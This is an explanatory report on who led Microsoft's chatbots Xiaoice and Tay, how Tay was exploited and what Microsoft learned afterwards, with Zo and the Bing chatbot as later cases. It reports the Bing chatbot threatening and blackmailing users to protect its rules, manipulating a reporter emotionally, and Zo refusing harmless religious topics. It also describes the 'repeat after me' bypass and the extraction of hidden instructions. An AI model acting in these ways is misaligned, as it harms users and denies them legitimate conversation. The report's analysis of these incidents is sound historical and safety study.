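# Who led Microsoft's social chatbots Tay and Xiaoice, and what happened afterwards

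## The two chatbots and the executives responsible for them

Microsoft released the chatbot Xiaoice in China on 29 May 2014. Its name means "Little Ice", and English sources also spell it XiaoIce or Xiaobing. Xiaoice spread to other countries, and in 2020 its team left Microsoft to form a separate company. Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for the United States, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew Tay within a day, after the chatbot had posted racist and abusive messages, and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised. It is hard to say who led the two projects, partly because the work involved more than one division and partly because Microsoft reorganised those divisions six months after Tay's release.

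Both programs were social chatbots, built for friendly, open-ended conversation more than for answering questions or carrying out tasks, as assistants such as Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana do. Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza dates from 1966, and its successors mostly ran on hand-written rules and aimed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) distinguishes social chatbots from these earlier programs by their purpose, which is to meet users' needs for communication, affection and belonging. To do that, a program must recognise emotion and follow how it changes. Lee described the thinking behind Xiaoice in Business Insider's *Microsoft taught a computer to make 'chit chat'*: "What if we stopped trying to be useful and just focused on chit-chat?"

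Xiaoice came almost two years before Tay. A team led by Li Di started work on it in December 2013 at Microsoft's Software Technology Center Asia (STCA), an engineering organisation rather than a research laboratory.

### How Xiaoice worked

*The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest description of the system, covering its sixth generation as of July 2018. It was written by four insiders: Li Zhou, Jianfeng Gao, Li Di and Harry Shum, the executive who by then ran Microsoft's AI division. The figures below are therefore the builders' own, from Microsoft's logs. The 2014 version was much simpler. It retrieved its replies from stored conversations, and Microsoft did not add a neural network that could compose new ones until 2017.

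The designers gave Xiaoice the character of an 18-year-old girl who was sympathetic, affectionate and funny. To develop the character, they collected the conversations of millions of people and marked each person as "desired" or not, depending on whether the conversations contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the desired group were young women, and the team modelled the character on them.

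At every turn of a conversation, Xiaoice's dialogue manager selected a skill, which then selected a reply. A skill is a module for one kind of conversation or task, such as comforting, storytelling, reporting the weather or booking tickets, and by 2018 Xiaoice had 230 of them. Text went to Core Chat, the general conversation module, and pictures and videos went to a module that commented on images. Particular inputs triggered the other skills. For example, a photo of food started a skill that recognised dishes, and an extremely negative message started a comforting skill. If several skills qualified, the manager chose between them using confidence scores, preset priorities and the session so far, and it usually let a running skill finish. Inside Core Chat, a trained classifier also checked for signs of boredom, such as a user typing "OK" or "go on", and prompted a change of topic when it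 found them.

Zhou and colleagues express this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The system observes a state s, takes an action a = π(s) under a policy π, receives a reward based on the user's response and moves to a new state. The best policy has the highest expected reward over time. The working program followed this model only loosely. Engineers wrote many of the triggers and most of the individual skills by hand and improved them by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues concede that the value of a unified model "remains to be proved".

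The system accounted for the user's mood through the state, which had four parts. The first was the user's message, rewritten to make sense alone, with names in place of pronouns. The second was the conversation so far. The third was a list of labels for the user's topic, intent (one of 11 kinds, such as greeting or requesting), opinion of the topic, and emotion (one of five types), including how the emotion had shifted during the session. The list also included the user's age, gender or interests if the system knew them. The fourth was a corresponding list for the reply, which set its tone and kept it in character. Classifiers trained on 10,000 hand-labelled conversations produced the user's labels, and the system used rules of thumb to derive the reply's labels from them.

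Core Chat then gathered candidate replies from past exchanges, the neural network and a store of sentences taken from lectures and news. A ranking model scored them, and the system picked at random among those above a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 2, human judges gave an average of 1.09 to a system that used both past exchanges and the neural network, compared with 0.87 for replies retrieved from past exchanges alone and 0.40 for those from the neural network alone. By 2018 about 70% of Xiaoice's replies came from its own earlier conversations. Filters removed inappropriate or out-of-character material from the databases. If no candidate was good enough, or the user's message was improper, the system used a line written by a human editor.

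A conversation in the paper shows how the parts work together. A user was nervous because his company had entered him in a singing competition. The conversation turned to Ashin, lead singer of the band Mayday, whom Xiaoice described as its idol, and the user asked whether it really liked Ashin that much. The system labelled this message as a request about music and Ashin, neutral in opinion, from a 25-year-old salesman whose mood had moved from sad and nervous to neutral. It specified a reply on the same topic, with a happy mood and a positive opinion, and Xiaoice answered, "Why not? You don't like him?" The user said he had no strong view of "him", and the system replaced "him" with "Ashin". Xiaoice then mentioned a song, *The Time Machine*, and offered to send it. The user typed "Okay", which the system expanded into a request to send *The Time Machine* so that a song-playing skill could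 act on it. A few turns later, the conversation reached the ticket-booking skill.

All this machinery was meant to raise conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns between user and chatbot in one sitting. Engineers can score a task-based program by how often it completes the task, but chat has no task, and a Turing test does not show whether people come back. One weakness of CPS is that a chatbot can drag out a session by asking "what do you mean?" over and over. Zhou and colleagues answer that they averaged over millions of users and, typically, one to six months, long enough for people to tire of a program that stalls. An average over sessions does not by itself count the people who leave, which is presumably why they also tracked the number of users. They kept adding task skills, which shorten a session when they work, on the theory that a useful companion keeps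 its users longer.

| Generation | Launch | Turns per session | "Active" users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| 2 | July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| 3 | August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| 4 | August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| 5 | August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| 6 | July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

Xiaoice's average of 23 conversation turns per session (CPS) compares with 1 to 3 for digital assistants, 14.6 for the latest Amazon Alexa chatbots and 9 for conversations between humans, a figure from the team's own user study. CPS reached 23 in 2016, before the neural network and the full mood-tracking module arrived, so neither can explain the rise, which complicates part of the team's account. The largest jump, from 7 to 19, came with the generation that added images and voice, and in a separate test the image-commenting skill doubled CPS in conversations that contained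 pictures. When the team tested the mood module on users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, CPS did not change significantly, although active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months. The team credits the module with holding CPS steady while they added skills that tend to lower it, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the totals alone.

The longest text conversation in the logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. Zhou and colleagues say they worry that users might become addicted, and they limited each session to 30 minutes to make people take breaks.

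### What the user counts measure

The last column of the table shows "active users", which Zhou and colleagues define as subscribed users. The 660 million therefore counts subscriptions, on more than 40 platforms in five countries, and some subscribers may have stopped talking to the chatbot long before the count. The figure dates from July 2018, but publicity around the 2020 spin-off repeated it. It includes sister versions under other names, such as Rinna, the Japanese counterpart, which ran on the messaging service LINE and could send users grocery coupons when a conversation suggested that they needed something.

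The other well-known number, 40 million, dates from 2016. Two weeks before Tay's release, Vanian (2016), in *How a Microsoft Research Project Captured the Hearts of Millions*, reported that Xiaoice had 40 million followers on Weibo and chatted with 15 million of them. In Microsoft's apology for Tay, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Lee wrote that some 40 million people were using Xiaoice, which counts all the followers as users. The 15 million figure is a better estimate of how many people talked to Xiaoice in early 2016, at least on Weibo.

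### Who was in charge

Satya Nadella was Microsoft's chief executive when both chatbots launched. He succeeded Steve Ballmer in February 2014, after work on Xiaoice had begun.

In March 2016 Shum was executive vice president for Technology and Research. Ballmer had appointed him to that post, effective mid-December 2013, in a memo that GeekWire (2013) published. Shum is usually known as head of the AI and Research group, which did not exist when either chatbot launched. Microsoft (2016) announced the group on 29 September 2016, joining Microsoft Research to the engineers who worked on Bing, Cortana and other products, more than 5,000 people in all. eWeek's *Microsoft Creates AI and Research Group* still identified Shum by his earlier title when he moved to the new post. He headed the group until 1 March 2020, according to Microsoft's staff profile, *Harry Shum*.

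When Shum took over Microsoft Research in 2013, he stopped leading Bing's engineering. In his memo, Ballmer assigned Bing's engineering leaders to Qi Lu for the time being. Lu was head of applications and services until he left the company in September 2016, as Fortune (2016) reported. Nadella then told staff, in an email reproduced in MSPoweruser's *Satya Nadella's email to Microsoft employees* (2016), that the Bing and Cortana engineers "will now report to Harry".

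Tay belonged to both Microsoft's research group and Bing. Snopes (2016) quoted Tay's website as crediting "Microsoft's Technology and Research and Bing teams", and *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) named the same two groups. At the division level, the executives in charge were Shum for research and, it seems, Lu for Bing, with Nadella above them both.

That answer is less certain for Xiaoice. The paper by Zhou and colleagues places the team at "Microsoft Search Technology Center Asia", apparently another name for STCA, and Lu was responsible for search from the month the project began. If the centre had the same reporting line as the rest of search engineering, Shum was not formally in charge of Xiaoice until September 2016. He was certainly involved afterwards. He co-wrote the paper, and in a 2017 talk covered by GeekWire, he said he had asked his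 team for a chatbot in every country of more than 100 million people.

The International Telecommunication Union's biography, *Peter Lee*, describes Lee as responsible for incubating research projects that lead to products, and its examples include "social chatbots XiaoIce and Tay". Other sources support this well for Tay. Business Insider reported in 2016 that Lee ran one half of Microsoft Research, known as NExT (New Experiences and Technologies), while Jeannette Wing ran the other. Edge's biography, also titled *Peter Lee*, lists FUSE Labs, the social-software group where Tay originated, among the units Lee oversaw.

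Lee's claim to Xiaoice is weaker. He presented it to the press as a Microsoft Research project, and VentureBeat credited Microsoft Research with Xiaoice, Rinna and Tay. Microsoft Research Asia, which Lee also oversaw, contributed to Xiaoice, and Zhou and colleagues thank people there, but they place the Xiaoice team in the engineering centre. NExT was about 18 months old in 2016, so it was probably created after Xiaoice's launch, and any part Lee played at the start would have been in an earlier post. The ITU biography also lists undersea data centres and data storage in DNA among the projects he incubated, and incubating such a range of projects looks more like sponsoring them than running a team.

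Li Di ran the Xiaoice team, and if only one person is named as Xiaoice's leader, it should be him. He led the group that started the chatbot and was still with it when it left Microsoft more than six years later. He was a vice president of the Asian centre by 2017 and a product partner there by 2020.

Lili Cheng is the nearest equivalent for Tay. She founded FUSE Labs, according to Microsoft's *Lili Cheng*. A Fastco.Design profile, excerpted on Microsoft's news site, called her director of the lab "where Tay was developed" and Tay "one of her chatbots". In the autumn of 2016, VentureBeat identified her as general manager of FUSE Labs and asked her about Tay's future. Both titles mean that she headed the lab that built Tay, but she did not necessarily manage the project day to day. The Bing engineers who shared the work had their own chain of command, and Derrick Connell was head of Bing and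 Cortana engineering by September 2016.

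## Why Tay failed: Microsoft's apology and the other explanations

In the roughly 16 hours Tay was online, it posted more than 96,000 tweets, or about 100 a minute. Much of the dispute over its failure is about how many of the offensive tweets Tay composed and how many its users dictated.

Microsoft released Tay on the morning of 23 March 2016, on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American woman, and Microsoft advertised that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Microsoft said, as Neville Hobson reported, that the team started from anonymised and filtered public data and added material by a staff that included improvisational comedians.

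Users of /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many people post to provoke, found Tay the same day. Know Your Meme dates a post about it to around 2 pm Eastern time. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He put the first thread at 11 am, which matches if he was using Pacific time, as he did in his later updates. In his account, the board then spent hours provoking Tay more or less at random. At about 4:50 pm (7:50 pm Eastern, on the same assumption), a user discovered by chance that Tay would post whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone published instructions on 4chan. Tay signed off shortly after midnight Eastern time with a tweet about needing sleep, so the trolls would have had the command for only about the last four hours.

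AFP's *Microsoft grounds foul-mouthed teen-speak bot* (2016) described tweets that supported Nazis, made sexual comments and insulted women and Black people. Other tweets denied the Holocaust, called for genocide or abused particular women, including the game developer Zoë Quinn. Microsoft deleted many of the tweets on 24 March.

Microsoft gave the press two explanations that day. A statement quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) attributed the tweets to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016) instead blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee published the apology on 25 March.

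Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay returned five days later, on 30 March. It repeatedly tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" and claimed to be smoking marijuana in front of the police. Microsoft said it had activated the chatbot inadvertently during testing, according to NDTV's *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Tay Messes Up Again on Twitter*. The account then became private. Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again* guessed that the line was an automatic reply to people who wrote too often, and that Tay had sent it to itself, so each reply triggered another. Thomas suspected that someone had hacked the account, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft's Tay Chatbot Trades Hate Speech For Olympic-Level Spamming In Floptastic Return* (2016), but a bug during testing is enough to explain the loop.

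### Lee's apology

Lee wrote in his post for Microsoft that Xiaoice had done well in China, and that his team wondered whether a similar chatbot would be "just as captivating in a radically different cultural environment". That was a reasonable motive for building Tay, but Xiaoice was a poor guide to what would happen on Twitter. Vanian pointed out that Xiaoice had learned from a heavily censored web, where watchdogs would probably have shut down people who abused it. Censorship may not fully explain the difference, since Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan without anything like this happening, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. The quiet launches in China and Japan may have made Microsoft overconfident about Tay.

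Lee also wrote that the team had carried out "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay. Other evidence partly supports him. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity and similar content. In *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, Sinders (2016), a professional chatbot tester and designer, observed that Tay had prepared replies about Eric Garner, a man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Sinders found none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate, a controversy over sexism in video games that involved heavy online abuse of women.

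The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) showed Tay apparently agreeing with a Gamergate supporter and later sending other users almost identical condemnations of the movement. The newspaper inferred that staff had stepped in, which would mean Microsoft was still adding filters while Tay was live. Thomas attributed the condemnations to one of Tay's built-in rules, but the change in its replies during the day fits the Post's explanation better.

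Lee said the purpose of the stress tests was "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience", which is different from finding out what a hostile user could do with it. But Lee also said the team had prepared for many types of abuse. Motherboard wondered what those were, given that abusive language was Twitter's most obvious problem.

Lee then blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability, and he admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Both Vanian and the Post noticed that he never identified the vulnerability. Companies often withhold such details until they have fixed the flaw, and Lee said that work on a fix was under way. But withholding them protected very little, because 4chan had published the instructions two days earlier and The Verge had described the command in an article on 24 March.

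Lee accepted blame for a failure of foresight, but not for the decision to release Tay on Twitter: "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time." He named nobody who had approved the design or the launch. BBC's *Tay* took the apology to mean that Tay's views came from nurture rather than nature, which is a fair summary of where Lee put most of the blame.

### The "repeat after me" command

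BuzzFeed News reported that one user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, but Tay replied that it was not one to comment on such issues. The user then used the "repeat after me" command, which could make Tay post the kind of remark it had just avoided. The command bypassed whatever had steered Tay's ordinary replies away from the subject.

Davi Ottenheimer, who drew Thomas's attention to the command, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that it explained almost everything that went wrong. A user typed "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the user typed something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user could then circulate a screenshot of only the last step, as if Tay had composed the remark. Ottenheimer called the command a backdoor and compared it to a shop's payment terminal that still accepts test cards. He said he had analysed tens of thousands of tweets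 and almost always found dictation behind the objectionable ones, though he gave no exact count. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest simply copied users.

Tay also posted some offensive tweets without such a prompt. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) reports that when asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied, "It was made up". Tay did not express consistent opinions, however. Within 15 hours it called feminism a cancer and also said that it loved feminism.

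It is harder to tell where Tay got the material for these replies. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) states that Tay absorbed language from the trolls and repeated it unprompted, and gives the Gervais tweet as its example. But Thomas thought that tweet looked like an ordinary error by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. If so, the association could have come from data that Microsoft collected before the launch. Thomas had at first claimed that dictated phrases entered Tay's language system and resurfaced later, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

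The dictated tweets therefore support both the attack explanation and the design-error explanation, since a user typed the words and Microsoft left the command open to everyone. The tweets that Tay composed are evidence of a design error wherever their language came from, because Microsoft had not adequately checked either the system's input or its output. They support the attack explanation only if trolls supplied the language, and nobody outside Microsoft has shown that they did.

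Outsiders also disagreed about why the command existed. BuzzFeed News called it a game, like another function that circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Users soon tried that function on a picture of Hitler. Fortune compared Tay to an earlier chatbot, SmarterChild, and suggested that Tay repeated people's statements to keep them talking. Thomas guessed that engineers had written the command for their own use during development and that it was left in because of poor quality control.

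In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas went further and traced the "repeat after me" command to ALICE, an open-source chatbot that runs on hand-written rules. Ottenheimer treated this as scientific proof. But Thomas's own test is evidence against the link. The version of ALICE he tried answered "repeat after me" with three dots and echoed only what followed "repeat this", while a rule he found online for "repeat after me" produced a reply telling the user to stop playing word games. He had no access to Tay's code and acknowledged that he might be wrong. A commenter on his blog who claimed to have worked on Tay wrote that it was really a search engine. Nobody can check that claim, although it would fit with the early Xiaoice, which retrieved its replies from stored conversations.

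Microsoft confirmed only that Tay drew on public data, was supposed to learn from conversations and had some filters, and that users exploited a vulnerability. Outsiders inferred that this vulnerability was "repeat after me". The screenshots, the timing and the company's reference to "commenting skills" strongly support that inference.

A later catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems comes closer to an official technical account. Microsoft created it with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and announced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), saying that the two had vetted the methods in it. Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, a copy of the catalogue's cases, includes an entry called "Tay Poisoning", according to which users coordinated to poison Tay's training data and this led it to generate more offensive material.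 PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces a later version, which adds that they did this with the "repeat after me" function. But the 2020 entry cites only Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article, and Lee never wrote that anyone had poisoned the training data. Unless Microsoft's staff drew on uncited knowledge, the claim seems to be based on the article and its Gervais example.

### Attack, design error or misjudgement

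There is a strong case that Tay was attacked deliberately. People set out to make it offensive, shared instructions for doing so and showed off the results. Xiaoice and its Japanese counterpart had not faced anything similar, and most of Tay's worst tweets would not have existed without these users. But the attack required no skill, and if a stranger could find the command by accident within a day, a tester could have found it before the launch.

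Sinders argued that designers are responsible even when users behave badly. People run into walls in video games to see where the game breaks, and they test chatbots the same way, so a bot that users can teach to be racist has a design flaw. Azeem Azhar, an entrepreneur quoted by Fortune, said Microsoft could have blacklisted terms, narrowed the range of replies, or used human moderators for the first few days, even if that slowed the answers. At 100 tweets a minute, moderation would have made the chatbot much slower, but the other two precautions were easier.

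Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, thought that such fixes did not address the underlying problem. In MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016), he wrote that Tay "simply had no idea what it was saying". Tay's reply about the Holocaust, "It was made up", supports his view. A blacklist would catch a slur that a user told Tay to repeat, but this reply contains no forbidden word and is offensive only as an answer to that question. Hammond wanted Tay to recognise when someone was manipulating it, to tell the person so, and to name its source when it used newly learned "facts" in public. He did not think that it needed to understand the whole world.

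Other critics objected to releasing Tay on Twitter at all. Sinders pointed to the platform's history of harassment, especially of women, and New America noted that Tay joined in the harassment of Anita Sarkeesian, a feminist critic of video games. After Tay insulted Quinn, she wrote that designers who do not ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed. People had manipulated bots before. In 2015, Gawker Media got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. NDTV's *Not Just Microsoft's Tay* recounts how a developer named Garvan said hello to the bot in his own online game and got a racial slur in reply, because a handful of users had spammed it with racist messages. In Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist*, Azhar said that any product manager knows users will push a system to extremes.

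Lee's defence was that AI developers have to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". Motherboard, otherwise critical, thought this was a good point, and Microsoft had missed the flaw in its user studies. But Microsoft could have tested Tay with large numbers of strangers without letting it reply publicly. Tay was already on Kik and GroupMe, where a slur that a user told it to repeat would have reached only the people in that conversation.

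## The lessons Microsoft's leaders drew from Tay, and how they held up

Peter Lee ended his apology for Tay, in Microsoft's post, with a plan for later experiments. He defended public trials by arguing that developers cannot predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", but he wanted them to enter each trial "with great caution" and improve step by step, without offending people. That last condition is hard to meet if developers do need to learn from mistakes in public, because some of those mistakes will offend someone. Lee did not say how much offence was acceptable, or who should stop a trial that looked too risky.

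### What the other leaders said

*Clippy’s Back* (Bass, 2016) quotes Lili Cheng, who ran the lab that developed Tay, as saying shortly before the launch: "I know we will get it wrong. Tay is going to offend somebody." This qualifies Lee's admission that Microsoft had not foreseen the possibility. Cheng expected Tay to offend people, though apparently not that users would organise to make it happen. After Microsoft withdrew Tay, she said the team had been "probably overfocused" on technical challenges when much of the problem was social. Lee's post made nearly the same point. The "repeat after me" command is an example, since it was dangerous only because of what people would do with it. But Cheng did not conclude that she should take fewer risks. She told Fastco.Design that her projects over 20 years had all tended to be "social, interactive, high risk, and ambiguous".

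The day after Microsoft took Tay offline, Satya Nadella emailed the team. "Keep pushing, and know that I am with you," he wrote, and he hoped they would make the episode "the rallying point". He also said that leaders must give their staff cover to solve the problem. This lesson about managing people makes sense if frightened engineers hide problems or stop experimenting, but it doesn't show how to build a safer chatbot.

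Nadella also had a business reason to encourage them, since he could hardly ask other companies to build bots while giving up on Microsoft's own. According to Bass, he had decided the previous October, during a flight with Qi Lu and Derrick Connell, that AI and bots would be Microsoft's next big strategic move. He was due to present the idea, "conversation as a platform", to 5,000 developers on 30 March, a week after Tay's launch. He expected bots to take over many of the jobs that people did with apps, and he wanted even sandwich shops and dry cleaners to build bots with Microsoft's tools.

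A year later Microsoft had dropped its plan to bring Tay back. In *One year after Tay, Microsoft is still big on bots*, Wheelwright (2017) reported on a talk by Xuedong Huang, a technical fellow and senior AI engineer at Microsoft, at a conference in Bellevue, Washington, on 18 March 2017. "Tay is gone," Huang said, and Microsoft was now supporting its successor, Zo. He admitted that "we didn't do a super, super good job" with Tay and said the company was doing "a much better job" with Zo. He explained that AI is about learning from data and that Microsoft had learned from what happened, but this explanation does not specify what the engineers had changed.

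Harry Shum's public statements were even more general. At a Microsoft event in San Francisco in December 2016, he promised, "We will push the boundaries and we will learn." Microsoft's article about the event traces the company's chatbots from Xiaoice to Rinna to Zo and omits Tay. In a 2017 post for Microsoft, Shum wrote that the company did not want to "put the brakes on" AI but did want to develop it responsibly. He asked for systems that were as unbiased as possible and whose workings people could understand. He did not use Tay as an example, though it would have been an obvious one, so it would be a stretch to call this his lesson from Tay.

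Nadella was much more direct at the London launch of his 2017 book, *Hit Refresh*. Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO* that Nadella said the episode had "really influenced our design principles". He said designers had to be able to "foresee these attacks", test AI and make sure that it did not get out of control. Lee had taken responsibility for missing one particular attack, while Nadella made anticipating attacks in general part of a designer's job. Sinders had argued something close to this the year before. But Nadella was still thinking mainly of hostile users, and a chatbot can also go wrong with friendly ones.

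Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay in an interview with the podcast *Hard Fork*, released on 10 February 2023. Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, quotes him as saying that the lesson was "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not "we should never do this again". Scott called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" and said Microsoft had since tried to build its AI principles into its work. In his account, this safety work let Microsoft move faster. When OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offered a new breakthrough, he said, there was less resistance inside Microsoft than one might imagine, because people knew how to prepare for a launch.

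Fear of falling behind Google explains Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI better than Tay's failure does, although Mollman suggests that the failure helped set Microsoft up for it. GeekWire's history of AI at Microsoft describes an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Bill Gates in June 2019, saying he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella forwarded it to the chief financial officer as an explanation of "why I want us to do this". A little more than a month later, Microsoft announced its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. Tay may have influenced the safeguards Microsoft applied to OpenAI's technology.

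### Which rules can be traced to Tay

The evidence of Tay's influence is strongest for Microsoft's AI principles, which both Nadella and Scott linked to the chatbot. Both had some interest in presenting an embarrassment as a useful lesson, but they were also in a position to know what shaped the principles. Nadella set out an early version of them in an article for Slate about three months after Tay's withdrawal. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes that article as the origin of Microsoft's later internal policies and traces two review bodies to the Tay episode.

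One was Aether, an internal ethics committee with members from across the company. It gave advice but could not make or enforce policy. The other was the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created to do both. ITPro dates the office to 2018 and says Natasha Crampton had headed it since July 2019. The office gave extra attention to "sensitive" projects, which might violate people's rights, deny them a service such as a loan, harm them physically, psychologically or materially, or involve the public sector. A chatbot that abuses strangers could count as a psychological risk, but most of these categories seem better suited to software that makes decisions about people. The rules were still in a pilot phase when Crampton spoke to ITPro, and she expected the whole company to be using them in 2021, five years after Tay.

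ITPro's reporter calls these policies safeguards against a repeat of Tay, but Crampton never mentions Tay in her quoted remarks. She comes closest when she says that Microsoft used to focus heavily on what its technology could do and now tries to explain its limitations too.

Aether was formed after Tay, but the timing alone doesn't show that Tay prompted it. GeekWire dates the panel to 2016 and ITPro to 2017, while Microsoft's *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences* (2017) describes it as recently announced. Microsoft may have formed it in 2016 and announced it the next year. According to GeekWire, by 2018 Aether was led by Shum and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, and Microsoft was using its stand on AI ethics to set itself apart from other technology companies. Shum had been the executive in charge of research when Tay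 launched, so he certainly knew about the case. That makes some influence likely, but the sources for this report don't quote anyone who set up Aether as saying that Tay was the reason.

Cheng has a closer connection to the guidelines for conversational AI that Microsoft published in 2018. In them, Microsoft advised developers to consider whether a bot could do its intended job responsibly, to set limits on its use and to design for the full range of human abilities. According to VentureBeat, Cheng wrote that "the lessons we've learned" from experience had helped shape the guidelines. VentureBeat made the connection to Tay, and Microsoft had other chatbots to learn from, but Cheng was very likely thinking of Tay.

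### Zo

Microsoft released Zo in December 2016, at first only on Kik. A spokesperson told Fortune (2016) that it was an experiment in "new conversation models". The narrower launch addressed one of the main objections to Tay, that Microsoft had released it on Twitter. It still gave Microsoft many people to learn from, as more than 100,000 had talked to Zo by the time of Shum's San Francisco event. Microsoft later extended Zo to other services, including Twitter.

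Microsoft said that Zo had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". In practice, Zo refused to discuss whole subjects. A Quartz writer tested it periodically for more than a year, up to July 2018, for the article *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo sympathised and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she got bullied for being Muslim, it answered that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It also brushed her off when she said a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but chatted happily about going to church on Sunday. If she persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo left the conversation, once with the words "like im better than u bye".

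The filter evidently reacted to particular words even when the rest of the message was harmless. Quartz called this "censorship without context". Such a filter is much easier to build than a program that tells an antisemitic remark from a Jewish teenager's remark about her own life. But it largely harmed Jewish and Muslim users, who were among the people Tay's tweets had attacked.

Microsoft told Quartz that it had designed Zo to guide users towards "topics she can better engage on" and that it was using better technology, rules and human input to reduce bias. It declined to explain Zo's reaction to "bar mitzvah" or to say whether Zo would ever be able to discuss such subjects. Soon after Quartz asked for comment, Zo became a little more tolerant of the words "Jews" and "Arabs". It tried to change the subject before it eventually left the conversation.

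The restrictions also missed things. In July 2017 a reporter for BuzzFeed News asked Zo about healthcare, and in its fourth message it called the Quran "very violent". When he typed Osama bin Laden's name, Zo replied that the capture "came after years of intelligence gathering under more than one administration". The second answer is bland, but Microsoft had programmed Zo to avoid politics altogether. Later that month Zo told Business Insider that Windows 10 was Microsoft's "latest attempt at Spyware", a remark that no list of sensitive religions and countries would have caught. These failures support Kristian Hammond's objection to Tay, that blocking terms does not make a program understand what it is saying.

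Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that it had acted to prevent such answers and that they were rare. Oddly, the reason it gave for objecting to them was that they would not encourage people to keep talking to Zo. The Xiaoice team measured its own work by the same goal, which has little to do with whether an answer is offensive. Microsoft said it was pretty happy with Zo and would keep it running.

Zo avoided a public disaster on the scale of Tay's, but Microsoft also said that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo, so Huang's claim of "a much better job" is difficult to judge. Other companies had found less drastic defences. Automat used models of how trolls behave to distinguish them from angry customers. Pandorabots required a human supervisor to approve anything a bot learned from one user before the bot could repeat it to others. Its chief executive, Lauren Kunze, told Quartz that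 groups from 4chan had tried and failed several times to corrupt its chatbot Mitsuku. Human approval would not have stopped Tay from echoing a user on command, but it would have let Microsoft restrict what Tay learned without banning conversations about religion.

Microsoft withdrew Zo from one service after another between March and September 2019.

### The Bing chatbot

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot for its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. In his interview, published three days later, Scott acknowledged that Microsoft would probably still make mistakes with Bing, but said that its preparation allowed it to "launch it with confidence".

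Within a week, users were publishing hostile conversations with the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Marvin von Hagen had obtained its hidden instructions and posted them on Twitter. When he later asked what it thought of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It added that "my rules are more important than not harming you". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times reporter, it told him it loved him and insisted that he did not love his spouse.

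Nadella's lesson about foreseeing attacks covers only part of this. Von Hagen had deliberately bypassed the chatbot's rules, but another user ended up in an argument simply because Bing gave a wrong release date for a film and insisted that the year was still 2022. The chatbot composed such replies itself, without users needing a trick like "repeat after me".

Microsoft said that long sessions could "confuse" the model and lead it to answer "in a tone that we did not intend". Ten days after the launch, the company limited each session to five turns and made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. It also changed the hidden instructions so that Bing would refuse to discuss "life, existence or sentience". Many users complained that the chatbot had become useless. Microsoft had also closed off subjects with Zo, but the five-turn limit was a more striking change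 because the company had advertised Xiaoice's average of 23 turns as a success. Microsoft gradually raised the limit to 30 turns.

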